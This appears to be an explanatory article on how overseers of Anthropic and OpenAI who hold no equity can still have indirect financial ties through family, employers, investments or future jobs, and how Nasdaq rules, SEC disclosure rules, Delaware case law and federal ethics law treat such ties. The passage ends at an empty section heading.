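# Indirect financial ties of AI company overseers who hold no equity

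## What does "financially disinterested" mean at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each have overseers, who hold formal power to check management and should have no financial stake in the company. At Anthropic, they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five members that elects most of the company's board. At OpenAI, they sit on the board of the charity that controls the business.

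Both companies have had a no-equity rule, which bars some or all of these overseers from owning equity in the company. An overseer without equity can still gain or lose from the company's fortunes through indirect ties, such as a spouse who works there, an employer funded by the company's investors, a holding in one of its suppliers, or the prospect of a job. Having such a tie is not misconduct, and the tie alone is not evidence that it affected the overseer's decisions. Whether it breaks a promise depends on what the company promised.

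### Who the overseers are

The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its charter in 2023. Only the Trust holds this stock, which lets it elect and remove a number of directors, rising in stages to a majority. The Trust can fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trust's designers described the stock's financial claim as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The stock had no economic rights by the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

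The Trust's power over Anthropic's board has limits. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, and under the 2023 design a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can also overrule the Trust if employees side with them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one such check: when the Trust fills a "designated" seat among its four, or removes that director without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A member of management therefore helps decide whether to contest the Trust's choice.

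Anthropic's trustees elect directors and advise the company, but they don't run it. In 2023, Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The term "financially disinterested" therefore describes people who influence the company's decisions indirectly, and it does not cover the directors they elect.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Terms last one year, and the sitting trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic (2026) put it in January. Nine people have served so far:

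| Trustee | Main job on joining | On the Trust | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to now | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 to December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
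| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 to now | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 to August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
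| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 to now | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor, Harvard University | October 2026 to now | |

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one seat was still empty when Stubbs joined. The second column of the table shows that every trustee arrived with a post somewhere else, most of them running a think tank or a charity, and so with an employer that had its own interests and sources of money. Anthropic said that Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest that might arise with RAND's policy initiatives, according to an explanation quoted in a discussion of the critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He had no equity to give up, so within months of the Trust's start, somebody involved had accepted that an overseer could satisfy the no-equity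 rule and still have a conflict.

OpenAI's overseers had more direct control. OpenAI began as a charity and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary (Fortune, 2026) and made the large decisions themselves. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

A year later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's supervisory role, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By May 2025 the plan had changed, and OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed in October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, which, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against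 stockholders' returns). The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, Fortune (2025) reported.

The OpenAI Foundation also came away with a stake in the company that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at $130 billion, just behind Microsoft's $135 billion. Anthropic's Trust, as an institution, earns nothing when Anthropic grows, but the Foundation's ability to do charitable work depends heavily on OpenAI's value. A Foundation director who owns no shares can therefore still have a professional reason to want the share price to rise. A no-equity rule for individual directors does not remove this interest in the company's success, even if one considers it harmless because the money is for charity.

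### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic has described its trustees' position in several ways, and the descriptions are not equivalent.

In 2023 Anthropic called the Trustees "financially disinterested" and added that the Trust's arrangements were "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". It did not define either term. The ordinary meaning of "financial interest" is broad. If a trustee's husband held a large block of Anthropic stock options, most people would say that the trustee had a financial interest in Anthropic, even if the options were in his name. But "designed to insulate" describes only what the drafters intended, so it could be true even if the arrangements did not fully insulate the Trustees.

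The January 2026 announcement of Cuéllar's appointment stated more flatly that trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic". But a stake is usually something a person owns, so a trustee whose employer takes money from an Anthropic investor could truthfully say the same. In July, when Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) wrote that trustees are independent of management and investors, and cited first that "they hold no equity in Anthropic". Holding no equity is the narrowest of these descriptions and the easiest to verify. Independence from investors could be a much broader standard that also covers who funds a trustee's employer.

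In its registration statement of 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". This restored the old phrase but added "intended to operate as", which commits Anthropic to less than the January sentence did. Companies can face liability for misstatements in such filings, so the qualifier is probably ordinary lawyers' caution rather than an admission that a trustee has a stake. Anthropic kept the wording in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, two days before its shares began trading.

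The rule may have stayed the same while different people at the company paraphrased it, so the differences in wording don't show that it weakened. But for three years outsiders had only the paraphrases. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained early on that Anthropic had not published the Trust's details. The post by loops on 7 October 2026 still described the trust agreement as not public. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the provisions governing the Trust remained undisclosed.

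Anthropic finally filed the agreement with the registration statement, as Exhibit 99.1. It is one of the 33 exhibits Rijo (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The agreement's text was not available for this account, which relies on the registration statement and reports about it. The definition of disinterest is therefore still unknown, as are the agreement's terms on five matters that determine how much the word means in practice.

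The most obvious indirect ties are through family and employers. A definition of "financially disinterested" that covers only the trustee's own holdings amounts to a no-equity rule, while one that also counts the holdings of a spouse or an employer is stricter. A fixed fee does not grow with Anthropic's share price, so it gives a trustee no reason to favour profit over caution, but it can give them a reason to want another term. The Trust's design helps somewhat here, because fellow trustees, not management, elect trustees. The power to remove trustees matters for the same reason, since a trustee whom the company could dismiss would have to keep it content whether or not they held shares.

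Anthropic announced in 2026 that Cuéllar had stepped down from the Trust to join the company. Whatever the agreement said about later employment at the time, it did not stop a trustee from taking a job there.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's rule was older than Anthropic's and in some ways better. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the new company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the charity's mission might conflict. OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example. In later descriptions of the structure, the limit on stakes appeared as a requirement that a majority of directors be independent, with the explanation that independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI.

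Suppose the board has seven members, three of whom hold stakes. All seven can vote on a new office lease, but only the four without stakes can vote on how much to pay out to investors. The company's constitution requires this recusal (stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest), so it doesn't depend on each director's conscience. Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust contain nothing as concrete.

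The voting rule could work only if someone recognised that a decision was one where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, and if the directors who voted had no interest in the outcome. Such a conflict is easy to recognise in a decision about payouts. It is harder to recognise in a decision to delay a product for another month of safety tests, since management may sincerely believe that shipping now serves both. The rule measured directors' interests by equity, so in the example, a director who owned none but whose brother ran the company's largest supplier would have been one of the four who voted. The rule would have excluded the directors with open interests and increased the voting share of the one with a concealed interest from a seventh to a quarter.

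The 2025 restructuring put two attorneys general in a position to ask for more. California's signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day. Jennings's aims included keeping the nonprofit in control and keeping the safety mission from "be[ing] diluted by the pecuniary interests" of the new company, according to *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, a reprint of the Delaware announcement by the local station WGMD. OpenAI accordingly committed to leave the nonprofit with the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

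Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, thought another concession mattered more. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and singles out the duty of the company's directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The group still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but thought it was a substantial improvement on the original plan.

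These commitments settle who appoints the directors and what the directors must weigh, but they don't test whether a particular director is fit to do the weighing. A judge has a duty to be impartial in every case but still steps aside when a sister is the defendant, because the duty doesn't remove the motive to favor her. Whether OpenAI's independence terms now extend to a director's relatives, employer or investments depends on the definitions in the two states' memoranda. A requirement for "independent" directors that doesn't define the word would not settle the question. If the old meaning carried over, equity is still the only financial tie that disqualifies a director from being considered independent.

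### Why anyone wanted disinterested overseers

Anthropic's reasoning in 2023 began with ordinary company law. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in stock, all of which pushes directors to favor stockholders' returns. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that suit them, but the general public can't, even though some businesses do it great harm. Economists call such effects on outsiders, good or bad, externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large, including national security risks and economic disruption.

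Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them accountable to the public. The Trust was an attempt to fill that gap. The argument is that directors who want to keep their seats care what the people who fill those seats think, so if the Trust fills most of them, most directors have a reason to care what the trustees think. If the trustees have nothing to gain from Anthropic's profits, they can judge directors by the mission. Directors then have a reason to, for example, insist on a careful evaluation of a dangerous model when investors would prefer to be first to market.

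The third step of the argument depends on the trustees being disinterested, and the argument fails if they aren't. Trustees who got richer as Anthropic did would amount to another group of investors with unusual voting rights. How they got richer doesn't matter. A trustee whose household would lose $1 million if a launch slipped by a year would face much the same temptation whether the money was in the trustee's own account or a spouse's. The reason for having a no-equity rule therefore applies to many financial ties that the rule doesn't cover.

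OpenAI's reason was more specific to its history. A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and once OpenAI's charity had a subsidiary with investors, a director who was also an investor could have voted for payouts to himself. Barring directors with a financial stake from voting was a sensible fix for that problem in 2019, but it understandably did not address every kind of conflict of interest.

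A rule against holding equity has the advantage that it can be checked, because the company keeps a record of its stockholders but not of who employs a trustee's brother-in-law. An old objection to disinterest itself is that removing an overseer's reason to favour profit does not give them a reason to work hard at supervision, so an overseer with nothing at stake may not be very attentive. This raises doubt about whether a no-equity rule is enough to produce good oversight, but it does not suggest that overseers with undisclosed indirect ties would do better.

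### Four ways around a no-equity rule

The indirect ties that matter at these two companies fall under family, employers and funders, other investments, and future jobs.

Family ties are the indirect ties closest to ownership. Spouses often share their property, in which case half of a spouse's shares are in practice the overseer's own. Money held by a sibling or adult child may never reach the overseer, but affection and loyalty can be just as strong as a financial interest and are much harder to measure. Conflict-of-interest rules often impute a relative's interest to the overseer, meaning they treat the relative's holdings as the overseer's own, but they differ on which relatives count.

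Financial ties through employers and funders are less direct. If a large donor to a think tank is also a large investor in an AI company, the think tank's president has a reason not to upset that donor, and perhaps a reason to hope the donor stays rich, even though the president's pay does not rise with the company's valuation. Dollar for dollar, both incentives are weaker than those from owning shares, but they are nearly impossible to avoid on a body whose members all earn their living elsewhere.

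Other investments include stakes in the funds that back an AI company, in the firms that sell it chips and computing power, and in its large customers. These categories overlap at Anthropic because, according to its registration statement, the holders of one of its share classes, Class N, are mainly strategic business partners. An overseer with stock in such a partner indirectly owns part of Anthropic. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives 19 November 2026 as Anthropic's first day as a public company. From then on, any fund can buy the shares, including one that holds a trustee's pension, so even a literal no-equity rule now needs a clause about funds.

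A future job differs from the other ties because the overseer owns nothing yet and may never get anything. The overseer only hopes for the job, and may not have told anyone. Disclosure forms have no good place to report such a hope. It becomes visible when the overseer takes the job, after the decisions it might have affected have been made.

### Four questions to ask of a tie

Lumping all of these together as "conflicts" would be unfair to some overseers and too kind to others. Four questions separate them.

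The financial interest may belong to the overseer, a spouse, a more distant relative, an employer, or an institution such as the OpenAI Foundation. The less directly the overseer benefits, the more one has to assume about loyalty or pressure to attribute a vote to the tie.

The size of an indirect financial tie depends on how much the overseer could lose through it. Suppose a trustee has $500,000 in an index fund, and 2% of the fund is in the company. That is $10,000, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost the trustee $2,000. If instead the trustee's spouse has $5 million of the company's stock, the same fall would cost the household $1 million, five hundred times as much. Both ties are indirect, but only the second seems large enough to worry the trustee. Ties through an employer are harder to measure, and the useful figure is usually how much of the employer's budget would be at risk.

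How much an indirect tie matters depends on the decision. A director with a stake in a chip supplier has an obvious conflict over a chip contract and a much smaller one over the choice of an auditor. OpenAI's overseers voted on particular questions, so they could handle such a tie by recusing themselves from the votes it affected. Recusal suits Anthropic's Trust poorly because trustees mostly choose directors, who then vote on everything, so a trustee has no separate vote on chips to sit out. A trustee could sit out the whole election, but with four trustees in office, that would leave three people to fill a board seat.

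A financial tie can make an overseer either too lenient or too severe toward the company. A holding in a competitor pushes toward severity, and an overseer who blocks a launch to benefit a rival has failed as badly as one who approves it to benefit a brother. Other ties push in no clear direction, and Matheny's seems to have been one of them. RAND advises governments on policy and Anthropic has interests in what governments decide, so a man with a position at both could come under suspicion from either side. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that RAND stood to gain from Anthropic's profits or anybody else's.

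## How does the law treat ties other than share ownership?

American law was dealing with indirect ties long before AI companies existed, but it has no general test for them. The Nasdaq stock exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Delaware's judges and the federal government each had a different problem to solve, so a tie that disqualifies someone under one set of rules can be acceptable under another.

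A hypothetical overseer is the chief executive of a charity with annual revenue of $400 million, $15 million of which is a gift from the AI company she oversees. She owns no shares in the company, so she complies with any no-equity rule.

### Nasdaq's independence rule

A company that lists its shares on Nasdaq, as Anthropic applied to do in its registration statement, must normally have a majority of independent directors. Under Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2), the board must decide whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with her independent judgment. The rule also lists ties that prevent a director from counting as independent, regardless of the board's opinion. Most of these ties count if they existed at any time in the past three years, so a director can't become independent by ending one shortly before the board reviews her status.

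Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if they worked for the company in the past three years or if a close relative was an executive officer there in that time. The same applies if the director or a relative accepted more than $120,000 in compensation from the company in any twelve months of those three years. Nasdaq proposed raising the limit to that figure from $100,000 in 2008, according to the SEC (2008). Fees for board service don't count, nor does the pay of a relative who is an employee below executive rank. A director whose daughter earns $300,000 as a staff engineer can therefore be independent, but not if she earns $150,000 as an outside consultant. Relatives include spouses, parents, siblings, adult children, in-laws and anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic employees.

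The item relevant to the charity disqualifies a director who is an executive officer of an organisation if the company paid that organisation more than $200,000 or 5% of the organisation's gross revenue for the year, whichever is larger. The same applies if the executive officer is the director's relative. The test covers the current fiscal year and the previous three. Nasdaq's commentary on the rule confirms that charities count as organisations.

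The $15 million gift is 3.75% of the charity's $400 million revenue, which is below the 5% threshold, so it does not disqualify the overseer. The same gift would disqualify the overseer if the charity's revenue were below $300 million.

A percentage is a sensible measure of how much a charity depends on one donor, but it lets a large charity accept a very large donation. The $200,000 floor is odder, because a charity with revenue of $500,000 could receive two-fifths of its income from the company and its chief executive would still pass the independence test. The commentary encourages boards to consider other cases where a director and the company both have a relationship with the same charity, so a board could find either of these people not independent, but it doesn't have to.

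Share ownership is not on the list, and Nasdaq's commentary explains that owning the company's stock does not by itself prevent a finding of independence. A director with $50 million of stock can be independent under the rule, because Nasdaq is mainly worried about directors who depend on management, and a large shareholder has good reason to stand up to management. Anthropic's Trust exists to counter pressure to maximize shareholders' returns, so meeting Nasdaq's standard would show very little about whether a trustee was financially disinterested.

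### Disclosure of related-person transactions

Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a public company to describe certain dealings with insiders so that investors can judge them, but it does not prohibit those dealings. The text, in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, sets three conditions for disclosure: the company must be a participant in the transaction, the amount must exceed $120,000, and a "related person" must have a direct or indirect material interest in it.

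Related persons include directors, executive officers and large shareholders, whom Carpenter Wellington's *What Public Companies Should Know About Related Party Transactions Disclosure* summarises as holders of 5% or more. Their immediate family members are also related persons, including stepchildren, siblings and in-laws. When a company discloses a transaction with a related person, it must name the person, explain their interest and give the interest's approximate dollar value. It must also describe its policy for approving such transactions and identify any that did not go through that process.

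An ordinary annual disclosure covers transactions since the start of the last fiscal year, but a registration statement also covers the two years before that. Anthropic's October 2026 filing therefore had to go back to the start of 2023, the year it created the Trust.

If the charity's chief executive were a director of the company, the company would probably have to disclose its gift. The gift is 125 times the threshold, and the company is plainly a participant. It's less clear whether she has a material interest in money that goes to her employer. Item 404 exempts a person whose only link to the other organisation is a seat on its board, a stake of less than 10%, or both. A chief executive has more than a board seat, so she couldn't use that exemption. The company could still argue that a gift worth 3.75% of revenue doesn't affect her salary and is immaterial to her, and Item 404 sets no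 percentage that would settle the argument.

The SEC has taken a broad view of what makes a company a participant in a transaction under Item 404. In 2023 Lyft paid $10 million to settle a case about a private sale of its shares before it went public. One of its directors had arranged for a shareholder to sell to an investment vehicle, and earned millions from the deal. Lyft was neither buyer nor seller, but it had approved the sale and secured some of its terms. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) treats the case as a reminder of Item 404's breadth. The company must still play some part in the transaction, so a payment entirely between other people is outside the rule, however much an overseer gains from it.

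### How Delaware judges assess a tie

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, sets no numerical limit. Its courts usually consider directors' ties when stockholders want to sue insiders on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the stockholders must first show that too many directors could not decide impartially. A director's friendships, job and donors can therefore determine whether the case proceeds.

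*In re Oracle* (2003) is the decision closest to a think-tank president's situation. Stockholders accused four Oracle directors, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of selling shares on inside information. Oracle had a committee of two other directors, both Stanford professors, decide what to do with the claims. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had once taught a committee member. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford alumnus whose family foundation had given the university $11.7 million. Ellison's foundation had also given millions, and he had discussed giving far more.

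The two professors had tenure and were not fundraisers, so offending a donor could not plausibly have cost them their salaries. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, still held that the committee had failed to prove its independence. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine reasoned that people act from loyalty and collegiality as well as greed, and that the professors would find it hard to accuse a colleague and two of the university's benefactors of something so serious.

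In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Martha Stewart controlled 94% of the votes in her company, and a stockholder argued that directors who moved in her social circle could not fairly consider suing her. The court disagreed. It required facts suggesting that a director would sooner risk their own reputation than their relationship with Stewart, and friendship or an outside business connection alone was not enough. The two decisions are compatible because the burden of proof differed. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, while the stockholder in *Beam* had to cast doubt on directors whom the law presumed to be independent. The same tie could therefore be enough to defeat an overseer's claim of independence in the first kind of case but not in the second.

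*In re J.P. Morgan Chase* (2005), a Court of Chancery case, was much like the invented one. One of the bank's directors was president of the American Museum of Natural History, which received donations from the bank. The court held that this was not enough to cast doubt on her independence, because the stockholders had not explained how the donations could affect her decisions.

Later judgments of the state's Supreme Court have been more receptive to stockholders, mainly because the justices have considered all of a director's ties together. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), a director of an energy company had been friends with its chairman for fifty years. The director worked full-time at a subsidiary of a bank whose largest stockholder was the chairman, and his brother worked there too. The lower court considered the friendship and the job separately and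 found each insufficient. The Supreme Court reversed because both ties were likely to influence him at the same time.

*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) concerned Zynga, a games company controlled by its founder, Mark Pincus. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The court inferred a close friendship, since people rarely share a plane with a casual acquaintance. Two other directors were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in Zynga and in a business co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's board had not classified these two as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The court gave that considerable weight, though it noted that Nasdaq's and Delaware's standards sometimes differ.

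*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a fatal listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The stockholders needed to raise doubt about whether a majority of the directors could decide impartially whether to sue, and they had been one director short. The disputed director, W. J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to a member of the family that ran the company and had risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on a question of governance, but the Delaware Supreme Court still found reason to doubt that he could vote to sue the chief executive, whose family had made Rankin's career. The court treated gratitude as a tie even though Rankin had retired and stood to gain no money from the decision.

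These cases decide whether doubt about a director's independence is serious enough to let a lawsuit continue. None of them shows that a director voted the wrong way because of a tie. For the charity's chief executive, a court would consider how much the $15 million mattered to her, whether she had solicited it, and what decision she faced. It could find her independent for one decision and not for another, a distinction that no fixed percentage can express.

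### What SB 21 changed

Delaware's legislature made such doubts harder to raise in March 2025, after several large companies had moved their incorporation elsewhere or threatened to. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) created a presumption that a director of a company listed on a stock exchange is disinterested if the board has determined that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria and the director is not a party to the disputed transaction. If the transaction involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also have determined that the director is independent of that stockholder.

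A stockholder can overcome the statute's "heightened" presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does. Family, employment and financial relationships can still qualify. The reasoning in *Oracle* and *Sanchez* therefore still applies after SB 21, but a stockholder now needs more evidence to invoke it.

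The change would affect the older cases unevenly. Zynga's board had classified the plane's co-owner as independent, so today she would start with the presumption in her favour, but the venture capitalists would not. Rankin would get no help because Blue Bell was not a listed company. For the invented overseer, the change brings Nasdaq's numerical limits into Delaware law. Her charity's gift is below the $20 million limit, so the board can easily certify her as independent, and that certification then protects her in court. It is less clear how much the presumption would help in a dispute where no insider is on the other side of a deal, for example one over a decision to release a dangerous model.

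The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026). It rejected a stockholder's arguments that the law unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies and could not constitutionally apply to transactions that predated it. The justices did not decide how close a friendship or how large a donation must be to defeat the new presumption.

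### The federal ethics statute

The law that treats ties to an employer most strictly is 18 U.S.C. § 208, a criminal statute for government officials. It covers the executive branch, independent agencies and the directors of Federal Reserve banks. A post at an AI company does not make anyone subject to it, though Ben Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, was subject to it as chair of the Federal Reserve.

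The U.S. Code bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. It also treats the interests of his spouse, his minor children and any organisation he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee as his own. The same applies to the interests of anyone with whom he is negotiating about a job or has already arranged one, though privately hoping for a job is not enough.

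This list of relatives is shorter than Nasdaq's, since it omits siblings and grown children, but § 208 covers ties to employers much more broadly. Nasdaq's payment test covers an organisation's executives, partners and controlling shareholders, while § 208 also covers a junior researcher there and has no 5% allowance. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), "the dollar amount of the gain or loss is immaterial".

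The statute applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. There must be a close causal link between the two, and a real possibility that the matter will affect the interest. The regulations give the example of a university researcher on a government committee that evaluates medical devices. A company has a contract with her university to develop a kidney dialysis device. She may help evaluate the same company's heart device, because nothing suggests that the committee's view of it will affect the dialysis contract. She may not evaluate the dialysis device if the contract would require the university to do more testing in response to the committee's concerns.

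If the charity's chief executive were a federal official with power over the company, she could not take part in deciding whether the company should renew its gift. She could probably help decide when the company may release a product, unless the gift depended on the product's sales. This is surprisingly lenient for such a strict law, but the regulations partly make up for it. In several of their examples, an official whom § 208 does not bar must still consider, under a separate impartiality rule, whether a reasonable person would question her involvement.

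Small and diversified investments are exempt. In a matter involving specific parties, an official may act despite holding up to $15,000 of publicly traded securities in those parties, including the holdings of a spouse and minor children. If the official and his wife each own $8,000 of stock in a bidder for a contract, their combined $16,000 disqualifies him from judging the bids. The limit is $25,000 when the holdings include companies affected by the matter but not parties to it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000.

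The exemption for diversified mutual funds has no dollar limit, so an official with $100,000 in general funds may decide matters affecting any company in them. For funds that concentrate on one industry, the exemption stops at $50,000, and an official must add together all the household's funds in the same sector that hold affected companies. Only funds registered under the Investment Company Act of 1940 qualify, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Use OGE Confidential Financial Disclosure Resources this Filing Season* (2026) confirms. The typical private venture capital fund is not registered under the Act, so it does not qualify.

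An official with a disqualifying interest can also ask for a waiver. Whoever appointed him must first decide, in writing, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. Members of advisory committees can get a waiver on the ground that the government's need for them outweighs the conflict. Both kinds of waiver record who accepted the conflict and why, and the public can request copies, with some information withheld.

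### When the founder makes the gift

Now suppose the company's founder gives the charity the $15 million from his own money. The charity's chief executive has much the same reason to be grateful, but two of the tests no longer apply.

| Test | The company gives $15 million | The founder gives $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's payment limit | Applies, but the gift is below the $20 million limit | Does not apply, because the company paid nothing |
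| Item 404 | The company probably has to disclose the gift | Does not apply unless the company took part |
| Delaware case law | A judge weighs the gift with her other ties | The same, and the gift matters more if the decision concerns the founder |
| 18 U.S.C. § 208 (if she were a federal official) | Bars decisions with a direct and predictable effect on the charity's finances | The same, but the effect is usually harder to show |

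Under Nasdaq's general test, a board could still conclude that a personal gift of that size interferes with her judgment, but no numerical rule would require it to. Even if the founder gave $150 million, more than a third of the charity's revenue, his gift would not count towards the 5%.

Delaware's judges care less about where the money comes from, and in *Oracle* the court counted gifts from Ellison's and Lucas's foundations. The donor's identity doesn't matter under Section 208 either, because the analysis starts from the charity's interest. But if the overseer voted to cut the founder's pay, her lawyer could argue that any later drop in his giving was speculative. The link between her decisions and the charity's interest would be much closer if he had promised the charity a fixed number of the company's shares.

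When an overseer's employer has a wealthy donor, changing who makes the payment avoids the rules with clear numerical thresholds. The remaining tests depend on somebody investigating and judging the relationship, usually after the overseer has made the decision.

### Which tests reach Anthropic's trustees

Nasdaq's independence rule covers directors, so it can apply to the people the trustees choose for the board but not to the trustees themselves. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the Trust an independent body, but not in Nasdaq's sense, and no exchange rule enforces that independence.

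Even for the board, the rule applies only in part. Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power in electing directors. Anthropic stated in its registration statement that it is considered a controlled company, and KSL's Reuters report attributes this to the Trust's power over the board. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent compensation and nominating committees, which is how Anthropic could put its president on the nominating committee. A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must still meet without management.

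The usual reason for the exemption is that a controlling owner can protect its own investment and doesn't need Nasdaq to choose its directors. That reasoning fits a founder with 60% of the shares much better than the Trust, which has no investment to protect. Nasdaq relaxes the independence requirements for Anthropic's board because of the Trust's control, but has no rule that tests the trustees' independence.

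Item 404 might cover the trustees because of the Class T stock. Its definition of a related person includes anyone covered by Item 403(a), meaning a beneficial owner of more than 5% of any class of the company's voting securities. Class T has no economic rights, but it is a voting class because it elects directors, and the Trust has all of it. The Trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees themselves hold the shares. The SEC's definition of a beneficial owner includes a person who shares the power to vote a security, even if someone else would receive the money from selling it. Read literally, these definitions make each trustee a related person, along with their spouse, siblings and in-laws.

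Anthropic could reasonably argue that the trustees are not related persons. Under a long-standing SEC staff position, which lawyers call the rule of three, if at least three people control an entity's securities and act by majority vote, none of them individually is a beneficial owner. Four trustees who vote on directors seem to fit. On that reading, the Trust is a related person but its members are not, and Anthropic would not need to disclose a gift to a trustee's employer under Item 404. The literal reading, which covers the trustees, serves the rule's purpose better, since any conflict would arise from a trustee's family or outside job. But the staff's position is well established, and it would not be unusual for a company to rely on it.

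The choice between the two readings has limited practical effect. The literal reading would probably require disclosure if Anthropic paid $15 million to a trustee's charity, but neither reading would if a founder or an outside investor made the payment.

Delaware's cases on independence concern directors, but SB 21 may offer a way to sue the trustees. Its definition of a controlling stockholder includes a stockholder with a majority of the votes in electing directors who together control the board. The Trust appears to meet that definition, and a controlling stockholder who uses that position for private benefit can be sued for disloyalty. A stockholder might argue that a trustee used the position this way if she got Anthropic to fund her charity. The argument is untested, and it would not apply to a trustee who was only lenient with the company because of who paid her employer.

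Otherwise, the trustees' duties come from the trust agreement and trust law. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the company could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees are supposed to resist the interests of these same parties, who are therefore unlikely to complain about a trustee who is too friendly to them.

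OpenAI's overseers are directors of a Delaware charity, so the courts can examine their ties directly, and the state's attorney general can bring a case on the public's behalf. If OpenAI's for-profit company listed on Nasdaq, the exchange's rule would apply to that company's directors, but not to people who serve only on the charity's board.

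## What happens when an overseer is related to an executive?

At least two of OpenAI's directors have had family ties that a no-equity rule would not cover. Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017 while engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, a tie that was public from the beginning. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020, had twins with Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor. Her tie to Musk stayed secret for months.

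### A $30 million grant and a board seat

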